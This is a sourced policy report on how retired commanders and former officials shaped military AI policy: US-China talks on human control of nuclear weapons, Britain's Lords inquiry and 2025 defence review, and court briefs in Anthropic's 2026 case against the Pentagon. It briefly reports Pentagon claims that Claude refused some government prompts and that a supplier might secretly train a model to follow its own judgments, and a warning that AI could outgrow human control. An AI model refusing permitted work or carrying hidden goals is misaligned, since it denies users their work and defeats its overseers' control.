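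Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote war games for the teams. Her scenarios featured an accident caused by AI and did not name the country responsible, so that nobody had to defend their own government. Even the first attempt included nuclear weapons. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

The teams also compiled a glossary because they kept using the same words to mean different things. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) lists American and Chinese definitions side by side without trying to merge them.

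According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American and Chinese teams had agreed by April 2024 that humans must control and be responsible for "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Colin Kahl, President Biden's under secretary of defense for policy until 2023, was leading the American delegation by then. The teams had met 11 times by January 2025.

### Shanahan's channel and its critics

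Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, joined a separate dialogue with Chinese experts in about 2020. He had run Project Maven and then become the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that his group had worked on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, then on guidelines for testing them.

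In one of the group's exercises, a weapon from "Green-Land" killed a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of a software error. The participants realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible could prove how it had tested the weapon. So they began drafting standards for investigating such incidents, including a promise to keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed the fault.

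The American participants met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to brief them afterwards. One former senior official on the team said that without Track II talks, AI probably would not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. The former official spoke anonymously and had an interest in the talks looking useful.

Critics worry that China uses such meetings to gather intelligence. The former official assumed that it did, and said the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing anyway. The two sides also disagreed widely at times. A Chinese participant once proposed a 75 percent safety level for weapons. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he responded, "One dead American?" He may have been joking. Shanahan told DefenseScoop he understood the pessimism but thought the talks were worth trying.

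### What governments put in writing

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, collected many of the official texts in a speech to a conference of Nobel laureates, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). His association favours binding limits. The texts vary a good deal in form and coverage.

| Date | Step | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
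| 2022 | US, British and French paper at the UN | Written, non-binding | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use; no mention of AI |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | Written policy | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions |
| 2023 | US-led declaration on military AI | Written, non-binding | Nothing on nuclear weapons, though the first draft had repeated the 2022 language |
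| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Each government's summary of the meeting | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | NDAA for fiscal year 2025, Section 1638 | Law, as a statement of policy | AI must not compromise the rule that carrying out the president's decisions takes "positive human actions" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution | Written, non-binding | Nuclear states should publish policies keeping AI in their command systems under human control |
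| Spring 2026 | US and Russian reports to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Written national reports | US: a human "in the loop" in all cases; Russia: human judgment plays a "decisive role" |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Each government's list of results | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents; nothing on nuclear launch |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Spoken account by a US official | Humans "always" involved in military decisions; no mention of nuclear weapons |

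The American wording of 2022 covers more than the commission asked for, because "informing" a decision includes the warnings and analysis that reach the president as well as the order to fire. The Lima text covers only the decision itself. Its sentence about nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI. The two leaders mentioned AI in a separate passage about developing it prudently for military use. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* summarises the agreement as a promise that AI would never have the power to launch a nuclear war. That is a fair reading of what the leaders meant, but it goes a little beyond what they published.

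Before Lima, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (Harjani, 2024) described them as a meeting of mid-level officials that did not aim for a substantive result, and suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a topic for later rounds. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who has taken part in the Track II talks from the start, called the official meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and said the two governments had arrived with different ideas of what was on the agenda.

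The NDAA provision is the only item in the table that is law. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes it as calling for a human in the loop. But Congress wrote it as a statement of policy, and such statements usually carry no penalty.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The first session was part of trade negotiations in September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, so it was not a defence channel.

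Later that month Xi visited Washington. The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. The Chinese list of results, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included the AI dialogue and the incident channel, and said the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an almost identical White House text, except that it uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

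When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

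Bessent gave this account in an interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is broader than the one in Lima, because it covers conventional weapons too. It is also much looser. A human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and by Bessent's wording the AI would still make the decision. A nuclear launch must count as a major military action, but so might many things that armies do every day, and nobody has said which of them do.

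### Shanahan's argument about warning and planning

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomed the Lima agreement but argued that it draws attention away from a harder problem. Automated launch is an obvious danger and fairly easy to rule out, but AI can also shape what leaders believe before they decide. He thought this influence was much harder to see and could give leaders false confidence.

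A launch order comes at the end of a long process. American doctrine divides command of nuclear forces into managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the president has decided. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems that support this work, and many ordinary military networks feed into them.

Shanahan described four ways AI could distort the process. Errors could spread between connected systems in the nuclear network, and people under stress tend to trust the machine. AI in ordinary intelligence and weapons systems could influence nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing it was there. Analysts could use language models whose mistakes end up in nuclear assessments. AI agents, which take actions on their own, could behave in ways nobody predicted.

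He also worried about AI that can reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers. A country that thinks its missiles can't survive a first strike has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, and keeping a human in charge doesn't remove that reason.

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. AI is already used in supporting work, however. Kimball quotes Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data.

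### How one satellite picture becomes three warnings

An invented crisis shows how this could go wrong. Two nuclear powers are close to war. A typhoon is approaching one of them, so its army moves its mobile missile launchers inland.

One of the other country's satellites photographs the convoy. Image-recognition software reports that the launchers are dispersing, as they would before an attack. An analyst with too much to read asks a language model to summarise the day's intelligence, and the summary includes the dispersal but leaves out the weather. An allied agency sends its own report based on the same photograph. Another program, which estimates the chance of an attack, receives all three reports and treats them as independent evidence.

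Suppose experts had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 before the photograph, and such a dispersal is ten times more likely if an attack is coming than if one is not. The odds start at 1 to 99. Counting the photograph once raises them to 10 to 99, or about 9 percent. Counting it twice raises them to 100 to 99, or about 50 percent, and counting it three times raises the chance of attack to 91 percent.

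Suppose the president's advisers report that three sources agree. Planning software offers a list of strikes, ranked by how many launchers each would destroy before they could fire. The president has ten minutes and chooses one. Humans made and carried out the decision, so the country has kept the promise made in Lima. The broader American wording might not have helped either, since human analysts also handled the information before it reached the president.

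In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced a similar false alarm. His warning system reported five incoming American missiles, but the sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov thought a real attack would be much larger, so he did not recommend retaliation. He could reason this way because he could see how many missiles the system was reporting, whereas a president who sees only "91 percent" has much less to question.

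People also count the same report twice without AI, and Shanahan conceded that some of these effects might not differ much from those of the pre-AI era. Good software could prevent the mistake by tracing each report to its source. Better image recognition might also have distinguished sunlight from missiles in 1983, which is the commissioners' argument for using AI in early warning. Whether AI would help depends on how well the software works in a crisis, which few people have tested. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* points out that developers designed most AI benchmarks for commercial or academic purposes, not for nuclear decisions.

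Shanahan also called language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" to be trusted with such analysis. Models have improved a great deal since then, but officers may check a more reliable model less often, so its rare mistakes could do more damage.

He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study how AI in ordinary systems might affect nuclear decisions. He did not want to stop the military from adopting AI. Disclosure would help in the invented crisis only if an adviser had time to follow it up. A president will also learn less from disclosure as AI becomes part of nearly every document.

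Kimball proposed firmer barriers, which would keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems and forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets. Those rules would have removed the ranked list of strikes from the example but left the 91 percent figure in place.

### How much the former leaders changed

The former leaders probably changed very little on the American side. The commissioners called the rule existing policy, and the three governments behind the 2022 UN paper described their commitment as "long-standing policy". The Pentagon did put a statement in its next posture review, as the commission had asked, but the wording is much closer to the UN paper than to the commission's text. The arms control experts whose meeting with the commission Klare described had also wanted such a statement.

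Kahl's career also suggests that the influence ran from the government to the Track II talks. He ran the Pentagon's policy office when it produced the 2022 review, and he took over the American delegation after leaving that job. The Trump administration has loosened other limits on military AI, but its 2026 report repeated the Biden-era language on nuclear weapons almost word for word, so Pentagon officials seem to hold this view whoever is advising them.

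The real change was the agreement of China, which had not joined the 2022 paper, and there is stronger evidence that the Track II talks influenced this. The timing fits, since the two teams agreed on human control by April 2024 and Xi affirmed it that November. The wording fits too, but the phrase "maintain human control" was already in the 2022 paper, and American diplomats could have brought it to Lima themselves.

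Most of the people who publicly credit the talks for the agreement have a stake in them. Kahl said that the presidents had "endorsed this principle" after his teams agreed on it. Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, traced the agreement to the glossary. That is hard to believe, because the glossary came out less than three months before Lima and mostly records differences. The lack of official thanks proves little, however. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the talks, said on Brookings' podcast that they let governments explore ideas with "total deniability".

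Xi would probably have agreed eventually without the talks. China gives up almost nothing by making the promise, nobody can verify it, and a Communist Party that insists on controlling the army has little reason to give software the power to start a nuclear war. The talks may have made the subject easier for Chinese officials to raise. But the official meeting in Geneva went poorly after more than four years of unofficial ones, which suggests that the unofficial talks had little influence within either government.

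Shanahan's disclosure proposal would be a better test of what a former leader can change, because officials had not already adopted it. No published government commitment on nuclear launch includes it.

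## Britain: the House of Lords inquiry and the 2025 defence review

Britain has twice given retired commanders a formal part in official advice on military AI. In December 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, mainly asked the government for limits on autonomous weapons. In June 2025 three outside reviewers, one of them a retired general, urged the government to adopt drones, AI and autonomous systems much faster. The government refused the committee's most restrictive requests and accepted all 62 of the reviewers' recommendations, but by late 2026 had carried out only some of them.

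### What the Lords committee asked for

The AI in Weapon Systems Committee began work in January 2023, chaired by Lord Lisvane, a former chief clerk of the House of Commons. Such committees question witnesses and publish a report, and ministers must reply but need not agree. Its members included Lord Houghton, a retired general who had been Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, until 2016, and Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary. The campaign group Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that the members all came from the core of the political and security establishment, though it found some of the recommendations useful.

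The committee called its report *Proceed with Caution*. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) summarises the report's four main proposals, which concerned a definition, human control, nuclear weapons and an international agreement.

Britain had a policy of not having fully autonomous weapons but no official definition of them. The committee proposed one that closely follows the Pentagon's. It also proposed a second category, "partially" autonomous weapons, for systems that make some of the decisions involved in identifying, classifying or attacking a target.

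The House of Lords committee called for human control at every stage from design to deployment, above all in choosing and attacking targets. It also called for a swift international agreement to ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, but left open whether the agreement should be binding.

The committee went further on nuclear weapons than any government had. It wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications, including early warning. The American commissioners of 2021 had wanted AI to help with early warning. Lisvane conceded that AI might improve it, but he feared that an enemy could corrupt the software or that officials would mistake a statistical guess for a fact.

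### Deverell's evidence

General Sir Chris Deverell, who had led Joint Forces Command before he retired, gave evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) in June 2023. He agreed that weapons need human control today, but only because machines still make mistakes. He could imagine giving up that control if a weapon could one day identify, choose and hit its targets lawfully every time. The committee thought human control also mattered because a person should bear moral responsibility for killing, which would still be true if the software improved.

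Deverell wanted a working definition of autonomous weapons. He said there was "something slightly odd" about a policy not to have something that nobody had defined. He added that a definition would show which systems did not qualify, so that objections to killer robots did not turn into objections to all military AI.

He saw no need for a treaty. He thought campaigners contradicted themselves by saying both that autonomous weapons could never comply with the law of war and that new law was needed to stop them. That is a fair point against some campaigners, but not against those who want a treaty to clarify existing law. Tsvetelina van Benthem, an Oxford researcher in international law who testified beside him, told the committee that even basic terms were unclear, such as how much doubt should stop an attack. She too doubted that states would agree on a binding treaty.

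Deverell's main worry was that Britain was moving too slowly. He said the Ministry of Defence talked a lot about AI but had "almost zero" in service, and repeated his view that 10 percent of the defence budget should go to digital innovation.

### The government's reply

The Conservative government responded in February 2024. The table gives its position on the main requests, as set out in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024).

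| The committee's request | The reply |
|---|---|
| Definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Human control at every stage | Accepted as existing policy, with the amount depending on context |
| Training that enables operators to override a weapon | Accepted, though operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Legal reviews suited to weapons that keep learning, with thresholds for a new review | Partly accepted: a material change would call for a new review, but no thresholds |
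| A swift international agreement | No commitment, because existing law is enough; talks should stay in Geneva |
| A worldwide prohibition on AI in nuclear command | No commitment, but "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times |
| Yearly figures for AI spending | No commitment, because AI is hard to separate from other costs |
| More openness about the ministry's AI ethics panel | Accepted: a promise to publish its membership, terms of reference and the minutes of six meetings |
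| Better scrutiny by Parliament | Accepted in principle, with no new procedure |

The government was already doing or planning most of what it accepted. It traced its position on human control to its papers of 2018, 2020 and 2022. The promise to publish the ethics panel's minutes looks most like a concession, although officials said they were already reviewing the panel's role. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* quoted critics who thought the reply only confirmed a course ministers had already chosen.

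Ministers rejected the definition because, they wrote, people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. They called this a threat to British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They also objected that the committee's wording was based on what a weapon *can* do, so a drone with an autonomous mode would count even if the armed forces had locked that mode.

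The first objection is weak, because the United States has had a definition since 2012 and has still successfully resisted a ban. Deverell's argument also counts against it, since a clear boundary would have helped ministers defend the AI they wanted to keep. The second objection is reasonable, but better drafting could have dealt with it.

The government's reply on nuclear weapons was less strict than the paper Britain had signed with the United States and France in 2022. The reply promised only political control, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it did not rule out software shaping the warnings that reach a prime minister.

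### The committee's members disagree

When the Lords debated the report on April 19, 2024, Lisvane gave the reply "two cheers", according to Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes the official record. Browne concentrated on the missing definition and said that in making policy, complexity "should not be a refuge but a rebuke". Lord Hamilton, a former Conservative defence minister who had also signed the report, was not sure he still supported its section on international law, because he was certain nothing would come of it.

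Houghton accepted the report and thought the need to keep humans in charge of lethal force was perhaps its most important finding. But he said some expert witnesses had turned a practical problem of managing a battle into an ethical puzzle, and he asked the minister not to let "undue caution" slow progress.

He began by declaring advisory roles with Thales, Tadaweb and Whitespace, all with some interest in military uses of AI. He had declared the same roles in July 2023, during the inquiry, as Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records. The companies would probably gain from faster adoption, so his plea matched his interests. Still, he had put his name to limits that might reduce their sales, and his listeners knew of the connection.

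### The Strategic Defence Review

After Labour won the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government commissioned the first British defence review with outside leaders. Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary general, led it with General Sir Richard Barrons, who had retired from the army in 2016 after running Joint Forces Command, and Fiona Hill, who had advised President Trump on Russia.

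The UK government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) says that military power now comes from networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems "making decisions at machine-speed". It proposes reserving 10 percent of the equipment budget for novel technologies. A member of the review team wrote in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) that no earlier review had protected money for future needs in this way. Deverell's figure was also 10 percent, but of the whole defence budget, and the number is too round to show where the idea came from.

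Ministers promised to double investment in autonomous systems by the end of the Parliament, spend £400 million on a new innovation body and put more than £1 billion into a "digital targeting web" by 2027. The Industry and Regulators Committee's *The relationship between the Government and the defence industry* (2026) records how Barrons explained the web to a different Lords committee in July 2026. In his account, satellites, aircraft, ships, tanks and mobile phones feed data into a secure cloud, where AI sorts the data, ranks the targets and assigns each one to a weapon. He said a similar network had let the United States strike Iran a thousand times a day.

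A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers were on duty at all times to approve them, each officer would have almost half an hour per strike. With two officers, each would have less than three minutes. Whether a human really controls such a network therefore depends a good deal on how many officers are on duty, and a rule requiring human approval would not settle that.

Defence Secretary John Healey's list of immediate actions in the review's foreword contains nothing on human control. The earlier policy seems to have stayed in place. That June, a minister told the Commons that Britain would follow the law of war and keep discussing lethal autonomy at the UN, according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*. The Lords' category of "partially" autonomous weapons would probably have covered parts of the targeting web, because the web's software identifies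 targets. Without that category, officials can describe the web as a data project and keep it out of the debate on autonomous weapons.

### What the government had carried out by late 2026

The cyber command that the reviewers wanted exists, and Vickers (2026) reported in November, in *Is Britain's Military Winning The War In Cyberspace?*, that it had recently marked its first anniversary. The targeting web is further behind. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published the same month by the London defence think tank RUSI, calls it a strong concept whose success depends on whether organisations, technology and trust can be aligned. The innovation body had a budget but still no director-general in July.

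Money caused the longest delay. The government had promised a plan for what it would buy, the Defence Investment Plan, by autumn 2025, but published it only at the end of June 2026. *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced extra money alongside it. Gray (2026), in *The UK's £298B Defence Investment Plan At A Glance*, described the plan as one of Starmer's last acts in office and thought it raised more questions than it answered. The plan did favour the reviewers' priorities. Shephard's *UK Defence Investment Plan* says it places a heavy emphasis on uncrewed systems.

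Barrons told the Lords the thinking was "quite good" but the action so far "pretty poor". He argued the plan would take more than ten years to make the armed forces ready, although ministers thought Russia might attack NATO about five years sooner. Small companies that had designed products to suit the review could not get contracts, and some took their business to Germany, Poland or the United States. Robertson said officials had told the reviewers their job was over on the day they reported, and had since given them one full session on progress.

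### Barrons's business interests

Barrons had been in the defence business for years before the review. The UK government's *Summary of business appointment applications* (2018) shows that he asked for official advice on setting up a consultancy on subjects including AI, robotics and autonomy, and on part-time roles with the contractors KBR and CAE. He received permission on condition that he stay out of the British defence market for two years after leaving his post and not lobby the government for two years after leaving the army. Both limits had expired by the end of August 2018, almost six years before the review began.

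By 2024 he was co-chair of Universal Defence and Security Solutions (UDSS), a consultancy of former commanders, officials and industry experts. The firm publicised his appointment to the review on the website of ADS, the defence industry's trade body, in *Strategic Defence Review to Address Growing Global Threats* (Grant, 2024). Days before the review came out, Grant (2025) wrote there in *Strategic Defence Review 2025* that UDSS members had played "a significant role" in shaping it.

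Barrons's interests were public, but the review's foreword did not mention them. In it, the reviewers introduced themselves as "a politician, a soldier, and a foreign policy expert", though Barrons had left the army nine years earlier. Houghton, as a member of the Lords, had to enter his company roles in a public register, a rule that does not apply to Barrons. Barrons was more open in July 2026, when he began his evidence by naming UDSS and his role in a City of London finance group, then argued that the government should use private capital to pay for defence.

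The objection to his role is that he sells defence advice and helped decide where billions of pounds of defence spending should go, while his firm advertised the connection. In his favour, Robertson outranked him, more than 150 experts tested the proposals, and it is hard to find a recommendation written to benefit one company. Most people who know how to build a targeting network have worked for the military, the industry or both. His later attacks on the government's plan show some independence, but he complained that ministers were spending too little, too late, and most defence consultants would profit if ministers listened.

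### Why the advice on speed did better

The reviewers had the advantage of working for the prime minister. They wrote that they had carried out the review "with, and not to," the Ministry of Defence, and that nothing in it should surprise the government. Officials could therefore object to a proposal before publication. The Lords committee wrote its report independently, and the ministry judged it afterwards. So the government's acceptance of all 62 of the review's recommendations is weaker evidence of influence than it seems.

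The two kinds of advice also had different consequences for the government. A definition would have applied at once and might have restricted weapons that nobody had designed yet. Accepting a targeting web committed ministers to spending that they could later delay, and they did. The war in Ukraine also strengthened the case for speed, because it showed what drones could do and gave the government a reason to refuse limits.

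The government would probably have bought more drones even without Barrons, since ministers had published a strategy for adopting AI in 2022 and every European army was studying Ukraine. The best evidence of the reviewers' influence is that the government committed to the 10 percent reserve and the targeting web, keeping the web's name and 2027 deadline. There is no comparable evidence for the Lords committee's influence, except perhaps the ethics panel's minutes.

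The retired officers' views differed less than the two reports did. Houghton and Deverell both wanted human control and faster adoption. Barrons, the most forceful advocate of speed, told the Lords in 2026 that AI would "quite quickly" outgrow people's ability to understand it and possibly to control it. He expected engineers to respond by building a second AI that would audit the first for compliance with British law and values and record its decisions.

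The record would be useful to investigators, but an auditor trained on similar data could miss the same errors, and somebody would still have to decide when its warnings should stop a weapon. In 2023 the Lords committee asked for something like this when it called for set thresholds that would trigger a new legal review of a weapon that changes its own behaviour. The government set none in its reply.

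## Court briefs in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, 2026

Retired American commanders had no official part in the Pentagon's January 2026 decision about what AI suppliers may forbid. In March, a group of them objected in court by backing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Other former officials, including a former director of national intelligence, later filed their own briefs. One federal court has since ruled for the company and another against it.

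### Two limits and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She ruled for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts she relied on.

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but never for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking those requests. The Pentagon accepted the terms for about two years, during which it gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement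 worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's limit on weapons was fairly narrow. The company objected to a system that would order a strike itself, but it seems to have had no objection to Claude reading drone reports, matching them to a list of targets and recommending a strike for an officer to approve. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International blamed on the United States. He said the company did not know whether Claude had played a part, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines.

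In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a clause Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the following January for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. Amodei gave mainly practical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

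Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers defence systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both a danger to the country and essential to it.

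On February 26 Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

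Michael afterwards wrote a four-page justification dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon first objected to a supplier deciding how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. A captain can't wait for an answer when missiles are heading for the ship. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some prompts from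 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

The Pentagon's other main argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Nobody can inspect a large AI model and be sure how it will behave, and Michael described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow its own moral and political judgments. Signing an "any lawful use" contract would not have removed that risk, because a company that thought a military request was immoral would still have a motive to interfere.

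The government withdrew much of Michael's memo under questioning. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the operation in question. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

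The Pentagon's best argument, which still stands, is about trust. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, and a military that distrusts its supplier has good reason to buy elsewhere. But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Distrust also doesn't explain why Hegseth told contractors to end even their non-defence dealings with Anthropic, or why his under secretary was close to a deal with the company the day after the designation.

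### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. It objected to the Pentagon's use of a law that Congress wrote to stop hostile actors from sabotaging government technology. It also argued that officials had skipped the required steps, ignored milder measures and punished the company for what it said in public. A company normally gets notice of the accusations and a chance to answer them before losing its business, but Anthropic got neither.

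Anthropic also said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it in alarm, and it estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

The government replied that refusing a contract term is not an exercise of free speech. That argument would be strong if Anthropic had only refused the term, because customers often drop suppliers over terms. But Amodei had also argued his case in an essay, an interview and a public statement, and Michael complained in his memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

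### What the officers argued in March

The first brief from retired officers reached the San Francisco court within days of Anthropic filing its lawsuit on March 9. It had 22 signers, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. They included former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force (the services' civilian heads) and Thad Allen, the retired Coast Guard admiral who led the government's response to Hurricane Katrina. The best known was Michael Hayden, the former NSA and CIA director. Gizmodo reported that Hayden also signed a letter to Congress about the dispute. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the brief at more length.

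Most of the signers' argument was about the rule of law. They accused civilian leaders of misusing national security powers as "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership", and wrote that a military grounded in the rule of law is "weakened, not strengthened" when officials act without a legal basis. Their experience gave them some authority on this, since service secretaries oversee large purchasing programmes and Hayden's NSA helped protect government systems from the kind of foreign interference that these laws are meant to stop. But judges seldom need help from retired generals to decide whether Hegseth exceeded his legal powers.

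On readiness, the officers warned that "sudden uncertainty" about a technology in wide military use could disrupt planning and endanger troops during operations. They did not mention the war with Iran, which had begun shortly after Hegseth's announcement. Commanders know this subject best, and a planner who loses a familiar tool in the middle of a campaign may well make worse decisions. However, the six-month phase-out reduced the danger, and retired officers were not in a position to know how heavily current operations relied on Claude. The government also cited readiness, but in support of the Pentagon's position. After an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

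The officers' third concern was that the designation would damage the "long-term viability" of partnerships between the Pentagon and technology companies, and so leave troops with worse equipment. Trade associations told Lin that contracts and partnerships had already frozen. But the Pentagon did not run short of suppliers, as Google, OpenAI and xAI were all ready to take Anthropic's place. The more likely harm is that suppliers, having seen how Anthropic was treated, will keep quiet about uses they think are unsafe.

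Neither Newsday nor Lima-Strong and Hendrix reported any argument from the officers about autonomous weapons, but other outsiders did discuss them. Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote that today's best AI "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Microsoft said AI should not "start a war without human control". A group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's limits on moral grounds. Four civil rights and digital rights groups backed neither side and argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude was already illegal because people had too little time to check its targets.

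Software engineers told the court about the dangers of autonomous weapons, while the former commanders apparently focused on purchasing law. The narrower focus made tactical sense, because Lin did not have to decide whether such weapons were wise, and a narrow brief can attract signers who disagree about them. A retired admiral could want fleets of autonomous drones and still think that Hegseth had abused his powers. Signing the brief therefore does not show that any of the 22 supported Anthropic's two limits.

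### The April version

The former leaders also filed briefs in Anthropic's second lawsuit, in the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which reproduces the docket, lists a brief from "Former Service Secretaries and Retired Senior Military Officers" on March 12. The same lawyer, Sarah Harrington, filed another on April 22, when the court was considering the case in full, but the docket lists its signers only as "Former Service Secretaries". The two briefs are nearly identical in length.

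MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026) summarises the April brief as an argument about the rule of law and the public's confidence that the military obeys it. The signers called it dangerous for civilian leaders to warn other companies away from Anthropic for reasons unrelated to national security. The summary does not mention autonomous weapons or readiness.

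It is unclear why the title no longer mentions the officers. The clerk may have used a shorter name. Some of the officers may also have feared punishment, since retired regular officers, unlike former civilian secretaries, remain subject to military law. But fear of Hegseth can't fully explain the change, because Hayden and Allen both signed a brief against him in another case that same month.

Leon Panetta also filed a brief for Anthropic on April 22, together with a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. Panetta, a former CIA director, was secretary of defense in 2012 when the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

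### Former officials on autonomous weapons

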